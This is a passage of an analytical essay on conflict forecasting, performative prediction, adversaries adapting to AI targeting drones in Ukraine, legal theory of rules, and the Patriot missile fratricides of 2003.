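The correct probabilities now score better on average than forecasts that exaggerate or play down the risk, but they beat "always zero" by only 1 percent. In general, where the chance of violence is *p*, even correct probabilities can't improve on "always zero" by more than a fraction *p*. Where violence is rare, good forecasts and uninformative ones will therefore have very similar scores.

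### The 2023/24 challenge

Thirteen teams entered the second competition with a total of 24 models. For each unit, they could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls, and the share of submissions at a given toll was the forecast probability of that toll. The main task was to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025 using data up to April 2024, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the actual death tolls. Because one year contains few wars, the teams also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October.

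The teams used very different methods. A preprint, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), describes one model that used topics from more than six million newspaper articles and another that treated countries as moving between a few states of conflict. One team used a simpler method, based only on each country's recent death counts.

The organisers set up simple forecasts for comparison. One, which they called "conflictology", was similar to that last entry. It treats the death tolls of the past twelve months as twelve equally likely outcomes for each month to come. On country-months from 2018 to 2023, its average CRPS was 49, compared with 57 for always predicting zero and 158 for repeating the last known month's death toll.

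The last figure is so bad mainly because of 2023, when the no-change forecast scored 679 and "always zero" scored 54. The forecasts for 2023 started from October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was at its deadliest, and a peace agreement followed in November. The no-change forecast most likely carried October's deaths forward through a year of relative peace. The no-change forecast had beaten "always zero" at country level in the first three years, but it can fail badly when a war ends.

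PRIO reported that as of February 2025, well into the real test, Conflictology still led the rankings for both countries and grid cells. The model in which countries move between states of conflict was close behind at country level, and the models of Mittermaier and colleagues came next on the grid. Mittermaier and colleagues write that the VIEWS evaluation of the future forecasts later ranked their models first among all the teams' grid-level entries. This ranking does not show whether they overtook Conflictology, which was the organisers' benchmark and not an entry.

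Their model works in two steps. First, a classifier estimates the chance that anyone will die in a cell in a given month. The classifier is usually a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data. Second, another model, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if there were violence. If the chance of violence is 3 percent, the team draws 30 of its 1,000 simulated death tolls from the second model and sets the rest to zero.

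The scores for the test years show how small the margins are. All of these are CRPS values for grid cells in Africa and the Middle East:

| Year | Tree model | Always zero | Past year, cell and neighbours | Last known month | Tree model's gain over zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.386 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 12% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.165 | 11% |
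| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.970 | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 | 1.457 | 1% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.250 | 9.750 | 4% |

The score for "always zero" is the average number of deaths per cell and month, so 0.144 in 2018 corresponds to about 22,700 deaths over the year in 13,110 cells. The tree model's 10 percent gain over that score is better than it looks, because fewer than 0.4 percent of cells in the training data had any deaths in an average month. A forecaster who gave every cell the same probabilities, even exactly the right ones, would therefore gain less than 0.4 percent. The tree model could only reach 10 percent by assigning higher probabilities of deaths to roughly the right cells.

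The tree model's gain almost disappears in 2021 and 2022, the years with the most deaths. Across the six years, its score has a correlation of 0.99998 with the number of people killed. The score therefore mostly measures how violent the year was and can't be used to compare the model's skill between years. But the small gains in those two years mean that the model, like every simple forecast, missed most of the scale of the violence.

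When Mittermaier and colleagues used the same data but reduced each distribution to a point forecast, its single most likely value, the average error for 2018 rose to 0.149, higher than the error from always predicting zero. The same happened in 2022 and 2023.

The model was better at predicting where people would die than when. Its forecasts for a given cell changed little over the year, while deaths came in bursts. In one Cameroonian cell near the Nigerian border, more than 99 percent of the forecast's 1,000 draws were zero deaths, but a significant number of people died. The model also predicted higher odds of deaths in quiet cells near active fighting, because it could not predict which of them the violence would reach.

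### Using the shape and type of a conflict

Many grid forecasts are blurred in this way. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) presents ShapeFinder, a program meant to sharpen them. It treats the last year's deaths in an active area as a pattern in three dimensions, two for location and one for time. It then searches the historical record for similar patterns and bases its forecast on what happened next in those places.

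To compare two patterns, the program calculates how much "earth" it would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. A conflict that lasted sixteen months and covered a wide area can therefore match one that lasted twelve months in a small area. Along the border between Kenya and Somalia, for example, one cell had deaths month after month, like the trunk of a tree, and violence branched out briefly into the cells around it. Schincariol found the same structure in Egypt, in Algeria and around the border between Mali and Niger.

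For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells of the Kenya–Somalia border area. ShapeFinder predicted this for 8 cells, and it happened in 7. Schincariol chose this example, but he also reports that ShapeFinder was more accurate than VIEWS overall. An analyst can also look up the historical cases behind a ShapeFinder forecast and judge whether they are relevant. But the method needs a year of violence to match, so it can't help with a first outbreak, and it can only predict outcomes that have already followed some earlier conflict.

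Another approach is to sort conflicts by type and forecast each type separately. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) tests this with types derived from the data rather than defined by experts. The three types were major unrest, local conflicts, and sporadic or spillover events. Population, infrastructure, the economy and geography did most to distinguish them. But knowing a conflict's type was little help in predicting how many people it would kill, how long it would last or how far it would spread. The paper concludes that sorting conflicts this way harms predictions of their intensity.

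One plausible reason is that sorting leaves fewer examples of each type, which makes the estimates noisier. Mittermaier and colleagues got a similar result when they split their map into six regions and trained a separate model for each. The regional models scored 0.138 in 2018, slightly worse than the single model's 0.130. If conflict did follow different patterns in different regions, learning those patterns helped too little to make up for having less data to train each model.

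Some ways of dividing wars into types might still improve forecasts. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) notes that researchers often fit one statistical curve to the severity of all wars, which assumes that civil wars and wars between states arise in the same way. Researchers don't yet know which features the two kinds share.

### What the forecasts are good for

Conflict forecasts are most useful for deciding which countries need attention and money over the coming year. According to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), the VIEWS model correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. The previous year's list might have done about as well, but ReliefWeb doesn't give that comparison.

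The predicted numbers deserve less trust than the ranking. In December 2025, VIEWS ranked Ukraine first for 2026 with a forecast of 28,300 deaths, but 59,600 people had already died there in 2025. It forecast 4,300 deaths in Sudan, where about 7,200 people had already died in 2025. Part of the gap is reasonable because the model allows for the chance that a war will end, but the VIEWS team also accepts that its forecasts tend to be too conservative. The December forecast for Sudan was also more than double the November one.

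Iran was not among the ten countries on the list, and by March 2026 the United States was at war with it. VIEWS may well have given Iran a small chance of a major war, but a list of the ten highest estimates would not have shown that chance. Agencies that want warning of new wars should therefore ask for the probability of a very high death toll in each country, as well as the central estimate.

People who use forecasts also need plans that make sense when the probability of war is low. A 2 percent chance of war does not justify evacuating a country, but it may justify cheap precautions, such as renting a warehouse or updating a contact list. Hegre and colleagues think forecasts can more realistically help limit the consequences of escalation than prevent it.

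Grid forecasts are too coarse for decisions about a particular day or place. The aid agency with the convoy could use one to decide how much food to store inland before a dangerous season, but not to choose between the north road and the river road on a given morning. Both roads might run through the same 55 km cell, and the forecast would cover the whole month.

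## Opponents who change their behaviour in response

Unlike a rain forecast, a conflict forecast can change what it predicts, because people may learn of the forecast, or notice what somebody does because of it, and act differently. The size of this effect depends on how the forecast is used. A VIEWS estimate of next year's deaths in a country probably has little influence on the fighting. But if a patrol follows a model's output to the same road every night, people avoiding it will soon take another road.

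Predictions can fail because opponents work out what a system looks for and then stop doing it, hide it or set out decoys. A warning can also prompt a defence that prevents the attack, so that the warning later looks like a false alarm. In all these cases, using the system causes the change, whereas the formula for steady drift takes the speed of change as given.

### A guard and two roads

Suppose smugglers send one truck of weapons across a district every night, by the north road or the river road. A guard can watch only one road, but tyre tracks show him each morning which one the truck took. In the 100 nights before he started, the smugglers used the north road 80 times, so his rule is to watch the road with the most past traffic. At first he stops about 80 percent of the trucks.

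Then the smugglers notice and switch to the river road. The guard's totals still favour the north road by at least 60 nights, so for the next two months he stops nobody. Going only by last night's tracks would let him react faster, but smugglers who worked that out would alternate between the roads, and he would still stop nobody. Any fixed rule has this weakness if opponents know the rule and the records, because they can then work out where the guard will go.

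The guard can avoid this by tossing a coin. If he watches the north road with probability *p* and the smugglers take it with probability *q*, his chance of stopping a truck is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* = ½ this is ½ for every value of *q*, so he stops half the trucks whatever the smugglers do. Other values of *p* do better against smugglers who keep their old habits and worse against those who adapt:

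| Chance that he watches the north road | Trucks stopped, old habits | Trucks stopped, smugglers fully adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 20% |
| 60% | 56% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Flipping a coin lowers the guard's success rate by 30 percentage points while the smugglers are still careless. Whether the coin is the better choice depends on how soon they would notice a fixed rule. Over 80 nights, the coin stops 40 trucks on average. The fixed rule also stops 40 if the smugglers take 50 nights to notice it, and fewer if they notice sooner.

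Tossing a coin to decide which road to guard is not always best. If trucks on the north road carry twice as much, smugglers will choose that road and get an average of one small truckload through each night. The guard does better by watching the north road two nights in three, chosen at random, which cuts the average to two-thirds of a small truckload whichever road they use. He no longer needs to forecast the route, but he still needs to know how much the smugglers can move on each road.

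The result of a random choice also has to stay secret until the truck has left, and the choice is awkward to defend. If a guard leaves the busier road unguarded because of a coin toss and loses a truck there, he will have to explain to his superiors why he ignored the records.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Write *θ* for the adjustable numbers in a model, *Z* for one case (the signs together with the outcome) and ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) for the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Ordinary training assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction they come from P(*Z* | *θ*), the distribution that results when people use the model with those particular numbers.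 The quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) over cases drawn from P(*Z* | *θ*).

A model's parameters determine both its predictions and the data it is later used on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a model's score on its training data therefore does not show how well it will do in use.

The usual response is to retrain. Developers collect the cases that arise under the current model, fit the best model to them, put it into use and repeat. If this process settles, it ends at a model that is the best one for the data its own use produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. They prove that it settles if

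*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the world to the model. It limits how far the distribution of cases can move for each unit of change in the model, measured by the same kind of earth-moving distance that ShapeFinder uses to compare conflicts.
- *γ* is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the penalty rises as the model moves away from its best setting. With a steep-sided loss, new data move the best setting less.
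- *β* is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change, and a small *β* means a smoother loss.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks towards zero if that ratio is below one.

Suppose a model forecasts how many trucks will use the north road each week, and the army posts guards there in proportion. The smugglers respond by sending 12 trucks, less *ε* for every truck forecast. With squared error as the loss, *γ* (the loss's strong convexity) and *β* (its smoothness) are equal, so the forecast is sure to settle under repeated retraining if *ε* is below 1.

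| Strength of response | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 0.5 | 12, 6, 9, 7.5, 8.25, … | settles at 8 |
| *ε* = 1 | 12, 0, 12, 0, … | alternates for ever |
| *ε* = 1.5 | 5, 4.5, 5.25, 4.1, 5.8, 3.3, … | swings widen until they run between 0 and 12 |

In the last row, a stable forecast exists at 4.8, and the model starts very close to it. But retraining moves the model away from that value, because the smugglers overreact to each correction.

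Perdomo and colleagues give a starker example, which closely resembles the guard's problem. The forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Repeated retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, each with the largest possible squared error, 1. The best forecast is ½, with a squared error of ¼. To benefit from that forecast, the guard has to turn it into a random choice, because the smugglers can predict what he will do if he follows a fixed rule such as "watch the north road if the forecast is at least ½".

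Retraining can also fail to settle even when the world responds only weakly to predictions, if the loss has flat stretches and so lacks the required curvature. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee of settling disappears if any one of the assumptions fails. But *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still settle without this curvature, under slightly different assumptions about how the data respond.

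Stability is also a modest goal. With *ε* = 0.5, the forecast ends up exactly right, but eight trucks a week still use the north road.

The theory's most doubtful assumption in war is that the same model always draws the same response. Perdomo and colleagues state explicitly that using one model at two different times must produce the same distribution of cases. Smugglers who learn from experience or buy better equipment break that assumption, so the stable point moves. The theory was also built with peacetime uses in mind. The paper's simulation uses real data on borrowers, but a formula determines how they react to a bank's credit model.

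### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning system can look less accurate than it is when its warnings prevent attacks. Suppose it gives 20 warnings of raids on villages in a year, and ten of the raids would go ahead if nobody reacted. The army reinforces every village, which deters eight of the ten. The record then shows 20 warnings and two raids, so 18 warnings appear to be false alarms when only ten were.

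A bad system can produce the same record. If only two of the 20 warnings were right and the reinforcements deterred nobody, there would also be two raids. The claim that the warnings prevented the other 18 raids may be true, but someone selling a useless system could make it too.

Software retrained on this record will estimate that a raid follows the warning signs one time in ten, although the chance is one in two when the army sends no reinforcements. If its threshold for a warning is 25 percent, it stops giving warnings, the army stops reinforcing villages, and raiders attack half of the threatened villages. The next retraining restores the warnings, and the cycle repeats.

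To estimate how often raids would happen if troops did not respond to a threat, analysts need cases in which nobody responded. Some occur by accident, when troops are busy elsewhere or arrive late, but the villages involved may differ from the rest. Leaving randomly chosen threatened villages undefended would give better evidence, but few commanders would agree to it. Captured plans or prisoners' accounts can sometimes show that raiders called off an attack.

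Crime forecasting is a similar case from peacetime. Perdomo and colleagues note that forecasts of where crime will happen affect where police are sent, and their presence may deter it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists predictive policing among the systems whose use affects their data.

A prediction can also bring about what it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a conflict, reinforcements sent because of a warning could convince the other side that it is about to be attacked and lead it to strike first. The warning would then appear accurate in the record, even though it had helped cause the attack.

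### Camouflage and decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence on how well recognition software works against an opponent who adapts. Both armies use inflatable tanks, dummy artillery and camouflage. These confuse both software and human operators, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. The study also reports that the software can identify disguises that fool the human eye. Both findings could be true if the software recognises the kinds of camouflage in its training pictures but does worse when the other side changes them. That would also explain why, according to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new footage.

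Opponents can also stop presenting the kind of target the software detects best. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, quotes a source who says the enemy mainly uses small infantry teams. A model that is very good at finding tanks helps little against them. The institute adds that new drones, vehicles and camouflage keep appearing, which makes it hard to update recognition models fast enough.

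There are few figures on how often software fails for these reasons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet attack drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets striking artillery and rocket launchers, but not attacking camouflaged targets. Because armies choose which videos to release, such footage can show that a type of failure occurs, but not how often.

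Ihor Matviyuk, the drone maker who said that camouflage keeps automatic targeting from catching even half of the targets, told Military Times that it works well in large offensives, where the targets are not camouflaged. If he is right, a good result early in a war or against an unprepared army is weak evidence of how the same software will perform against opponents who have had time to hide.

### Where adaptation has helped the software

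Jamming prompted the clearest success for AI in this war, which was software that keeps a drone on course to its target after the radio link fails. Ordinary attack drones depend on that link to a pilot, so both armies learned to jam it. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who joined a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 excited about the technology and left six months later "a bit disillusioned", with jamming among his complaints. Another response was to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect.

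CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the manufacturer Yaroslav Azhnyuk says one brigade's rate rose from 20 to 80 percent with his products. Earlier software followed a patch of pixels and could lose it in a shadow, while his recognises the target itself as it passes through shadows or trees. His results are preliminary and he sells the product, but CSIS's interviews are consistent with them.

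These figures don't contradict Matviyuk's, because they measure only how often a drone reaches a target that somebody has already picked out. They leave out targets that nobody found. If an army finds 45 of 100 vehicles and hits 80 percent of those, it hits 36. Following a chosen vehicle for the last stretch of the flight is also easier than finding it, since the other side has little time to change the vehicle's appearance.

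Drones with AI have since spread quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither side was using them at scale. By July 2026, Trench Art was describing large numbers of autonomous drones hitting Russian supply lines. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) credits a combination of air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming with helping Ukraine retake territory while risking fewer soldiers. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia uses AI-powered drones too.

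Some recognition problems remain even with better navigation. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that software could distinguish a tank from a person but not yet a soldier from a civilian, partly because most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras.

### How fast each side changes

Samuel Bendett, a drone expert cited by CEPA, estimates that Russia and Ukraine develop new drones and new defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko says the cycle usually takes a few months, but sometimes a few weeks. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, said in September 2026 that technology at the front could change within several months. These estimates roughly agree, though they are informed impressions rather than counts.

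Developers have to update a system faster than the opponent makes it obsolete. Suppose the opponent changes tactics every 12 weeks, and each change makes the current software unreliable. If developers need two weeks to gather examples, retrain and install the new version, the software is up to date for ten weeks out of 12. If they need eight weeks, it is up to date for four. If the opponent began changing tactics every four weeks, the faster team would still have up-to-date software half the time, but the slower team would never have it.

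Ukrainian developers have organised their work around opponents who adapt. CSIS found that they use small models, trained on small datasets, that are quick to retrain and run on cheap chips. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) describes how developers updated Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-information system, in days rather than months while units were using it in combat. She also warns that fast adoption can leave forces with brittle systems that nobody has tested against an adversary.

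The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements dating from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to the country between 2022 and 2024, and the next model could resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, writes that Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while the Lancet's makers respond within weeks to problems that operators report. This exaggerates the gap because it compares whole programmes with changes to an existing weapon, and elsewhere he puts adversaries' cycles at six to 18 months. He argues more convincingly that laboratory scores predict combat results poorly once opponents use countermeasures, because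 a controlled test cannot reproduce them. Some countermeasures don't exist until opponents have seen the system in action. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training, which would help with the countermeasures that testers can imagine.

Adapting quickly does not give either side a lasting lead. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, written after visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, reported that Ukrainian tactical leaders thought Russia had moved slightly ahead in adapting its tactics. By the summer of 2026, Tucker described a Ukrainian advantage. Berlinska wants engineers to forecast Russian technology six months to a year ahead, so that Ukraine can prepare before a new threat appears. At the pace Bendett describes, they would have to predict between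 two and 26 rounds of adaptation.

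## Fixed rules and thresholds that outlive their assumptions

A decision rule can fail even if no opponent tries to defeat it. The aid agency's threshold for the north road, for example, went out of date when blockages began to do more harm. Anyone who writes a rule in advance relies on later cases resembling the ones they have in mind. Lawmakers do too, and legal philosophers have closely examined how this can go wrong.

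### Why no rule fits every case

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues that a large society can't give each person separate instructions, so most of its laws have to refer to general classes of people, acts and things. He adds that such laws work only if people can recognise which particular cases belong to those classes.

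Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the rule's core, the doubtful ones its penumbra, and this uncertainty "open texture". A park committee in the 1950s could not have decided whether to admit electric scooters, because they did not yet exist.

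The American lawyer Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core cases of a rule depend on its purpose. Suppose patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought that nobody could say whether a rule against vehicles should keep it out without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, treats the deeper issue as how closely a legal system holds to the wording of its rules, which can vary between systems. A simple threshold in software leaves no such choice, because the program compares a score with a number without any information about the purpose of the comparison.

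*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) explains why rules misfire even in familiar cases. A rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose, and it nearly always covers too much or too little. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule, meant only to prevent a nuisance, keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but doesn't cover bears. Staff who let the guide dog in are treating the rule as a rule of thumb. If they turn it away because of the rule, the generalisation is what Schauer calls entrenched, meaning that it counts as a reason even where it defeats its own purpose.

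The harm an entrenched rule does depends on how often it gives the wrong result, and that can change while the wording stays the same. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule does little harm in a town with one guide dog. If a school for blind people opens next door, the restaurant will turn away customers with guide dogs every day.

### What rules offer in return

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers who set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour decide beforehand which speeds are unlawful, whereas a standard such as "drive safely" leaves a court to decide afterwards whether a particular driver was safe. Rules usually cost more than standards to write but less to apply.

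Rules therefore suit situations that recur often in much the same form. Suppose the agency's planners spent 60 hours working out their threshold, and it saves the logistics officer half an hour of thought each morning. Conditions must hold for 120 mornings before the rule has saved as much time as it took to write. In the convoy example, the armed group began keeping trucks in April, after about 90 mornings, so the rule was out of date after saving only about 45 hours.

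In air defence, speed matters more than saving staff time. A crew with one minute to identify a missile has no time to discuss the purpose of its instructions. Rules also make people's behaviour consistent, so a pilot who knows when a battery will fire can plan a route around it.

Fixed rules also make it easier to hold people accountable. Schauer describes a police officer who may measure speeds and issue tickets, but may not decide which speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers to excuse. A reviewer can compare what she did with what the rule required. If she followed a bad rule, whoever wrote it or kept it in force is responsible, and reviewing only her conduct will miss the problem.

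Schauer also describes a compromise in which people judge each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule as one of those merits. That would let the guide dog in without requiring a debate about every dog. But it takes time and an understanding of the rule's purpose, and the people operating an automated weapon may have neither.

Kaplow points out that a law's level of detail is a separate question from when someone decides its content. A rule that covers too much can therefore become more precise and still be a rule. But a more precise rule relies on more assumptions, and in a changing conflict any of them may stop being true.

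### How a change in traffic reverses the meaning of an alarm

A rule can also go out of date because the mix of cases changes. Suppose an air-defence rule flags 99 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of friendly ones. (A track is a radar system's record of one moving object.) If *h* is the share of tracks that are hostile, the share of alarms that are right is

0.99*h* / (0.99*h* + 0.001(1 − *h*)).

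The results for 10 million tracks are:

| Hostile tracks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

The rule and its error rates are the same in every row, but an alarm nearly always means an enemy in the top row and nearly always means a friend in the bottom row. A technician who checked the software in both situations would find it working as designed.

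The right response to an alarm changes too. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the crew should fire only when an alarm is more likely right than wrong. They should therefore fire on every alarm in the top row, but doing so in the bottom row would mean hitting 10,000 friendly tracks to stop 99 missiles. That would make sense only if each missile that got through did about a hundred times as much harm as the loss of a friendly aircraft.

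One remedy is a second check. Armed forces use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a battery sends a signal and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. Suppose the battery raises an alarm only if it also gets no answer, that missiles never answer, and that transponder failures are unrelated to how an aircraft is flying. If one friendly aircraft in 1,000 fails to answer, the false alarms in the bottom row fall from 10,000 to 10, and 91 percent of alarms are right again. If one in ten fails to answer, 1,000 false alarms remain and only 9 percent of alarms are right.

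The lack of a transponder reply is strong evidence of an enemy only where friendly transponders are reliable, so a rule that treats silence as hostile also depends on other people maintaining their equipment.

### How the Patriot got its automatic mode

The Patriot battery's automatic mode grew out of a system built for nuclear war. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that an engineer at one of the main contractors told him they had adapted the automatic firing logic from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot operates in lower, much busier airspace, where objects are easier to confuse.

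Early studies, in which Hawley took part, suggested that the Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When the system entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use that mode. That changed in the 1991 war with Iraq, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but by his account it had no effect.

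American and allied forces took about 60 Patriot fire units to the 2003 war in Iraq. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, they engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, which the board put at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The crews had software and training suited to a heavy missile attack. Their procedure was largely automatic, and they were told to trust the system. The board concluded that the software, training and procedure were a poor match for the war the crews were in.

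The ratio of 4,000 to 1 still understates the problem, because many batteries could detect each aircraft. The board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Even with one million, two shootdowns would be an error rate of 0.0002 percent. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so those two shootdowns were about 18 percent of engagements.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning from a mission over Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the second jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Patriot missile hit the jet at 17,938 feet, just after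 it had begun its descent, and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The Patriot system identified missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. The criteria were very broad because the designers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

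The Tornado's crew had no warning that their transponder wasn't responding. Ground staff had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any signal during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The crew could have used a procedure for returning without IFF only if they had known about the fault.

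The Patriot crew had few other ways to identify the object. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Board suspected that the poor communications had made the codes harder to obtain.

### What the rules caused and what other failures caused

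The Board named eight contributory factors without ranking them. Some were rules that worked as written, and others were faults or shortages:

| Factor | Type | What the Board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria | Rule | Far too broad for the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement | Rule | Not robust enough to stop the crew firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Firing doctrine and training | Rule and training | If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
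| Return route and airspace control | Rule and planning | Planners who allowed for the Patriots might have chosen another route |
| Instructions for flying without IFF | Rule | Misleading |
| Tornado's transponder | Fault | A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement |
| Battery operating alone | Shortage | A wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friend |
| Mode 1 codes | Shortage | Their absence made the accident more likely |

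The Board was certain that a working alternative to the failed transponder would have saved the aircraft, but it was not certain of this for any other item in the table. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military account of US Central Command's investigation, attributes the misidentification to the transponder failure. Central Command also found that the crew had followed existing procedures.

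One aircraft's broken transponder was only part of the cause. Such a fault does not normally kill anyone, but here it did because the missile criteria counted silence and a descent towards the battery as signs of a missile, and because doctrine called for the crew to engage early. These rules endangered every aircraft that came down towards a battery with its transponder silent.

The missile criteria relied on friendly aircraft answering with their transponders, an assumption that had been doubtful for years before the war in Iraq. The Defense Science Board writes that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war and had done so in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it.

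The argument for the broad criteria is that they would have caught an anti-radiation missile if Iraq had one that nobody knew about. Tighter criteria might have missed it, and the Patriot crew might have died. The Board was in effect relying on the intelligence about Iraq's arsenal. That seems the better choice given how many friendly aircraft were in the sky, but it would have meant rewriting the criteria for every new opponent.

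Training made the broad criteria more dangerous. The crew were fully trained, but they had practised recognising generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. They had also learned to trust the system, which encourages automation bias. A person decided to fire, but other people had settled nearly everything that led to that decision long before.

### The F/A-18 and a safeguard that failed

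After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. A battery could then track and classify objects but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from central Iraq to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, destroying one of the F/A-18s and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

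Each rule made sense alone, because automatic mode saved time against real missiles and standby gave people a chance to check. But with the batteries in automatic mode, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know they were in that mode or forgot it under pressure.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes instead that the missile track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference between radars, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the jet while searching for the nonexistent missile. Of the two accounts, only Hawley's explains how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

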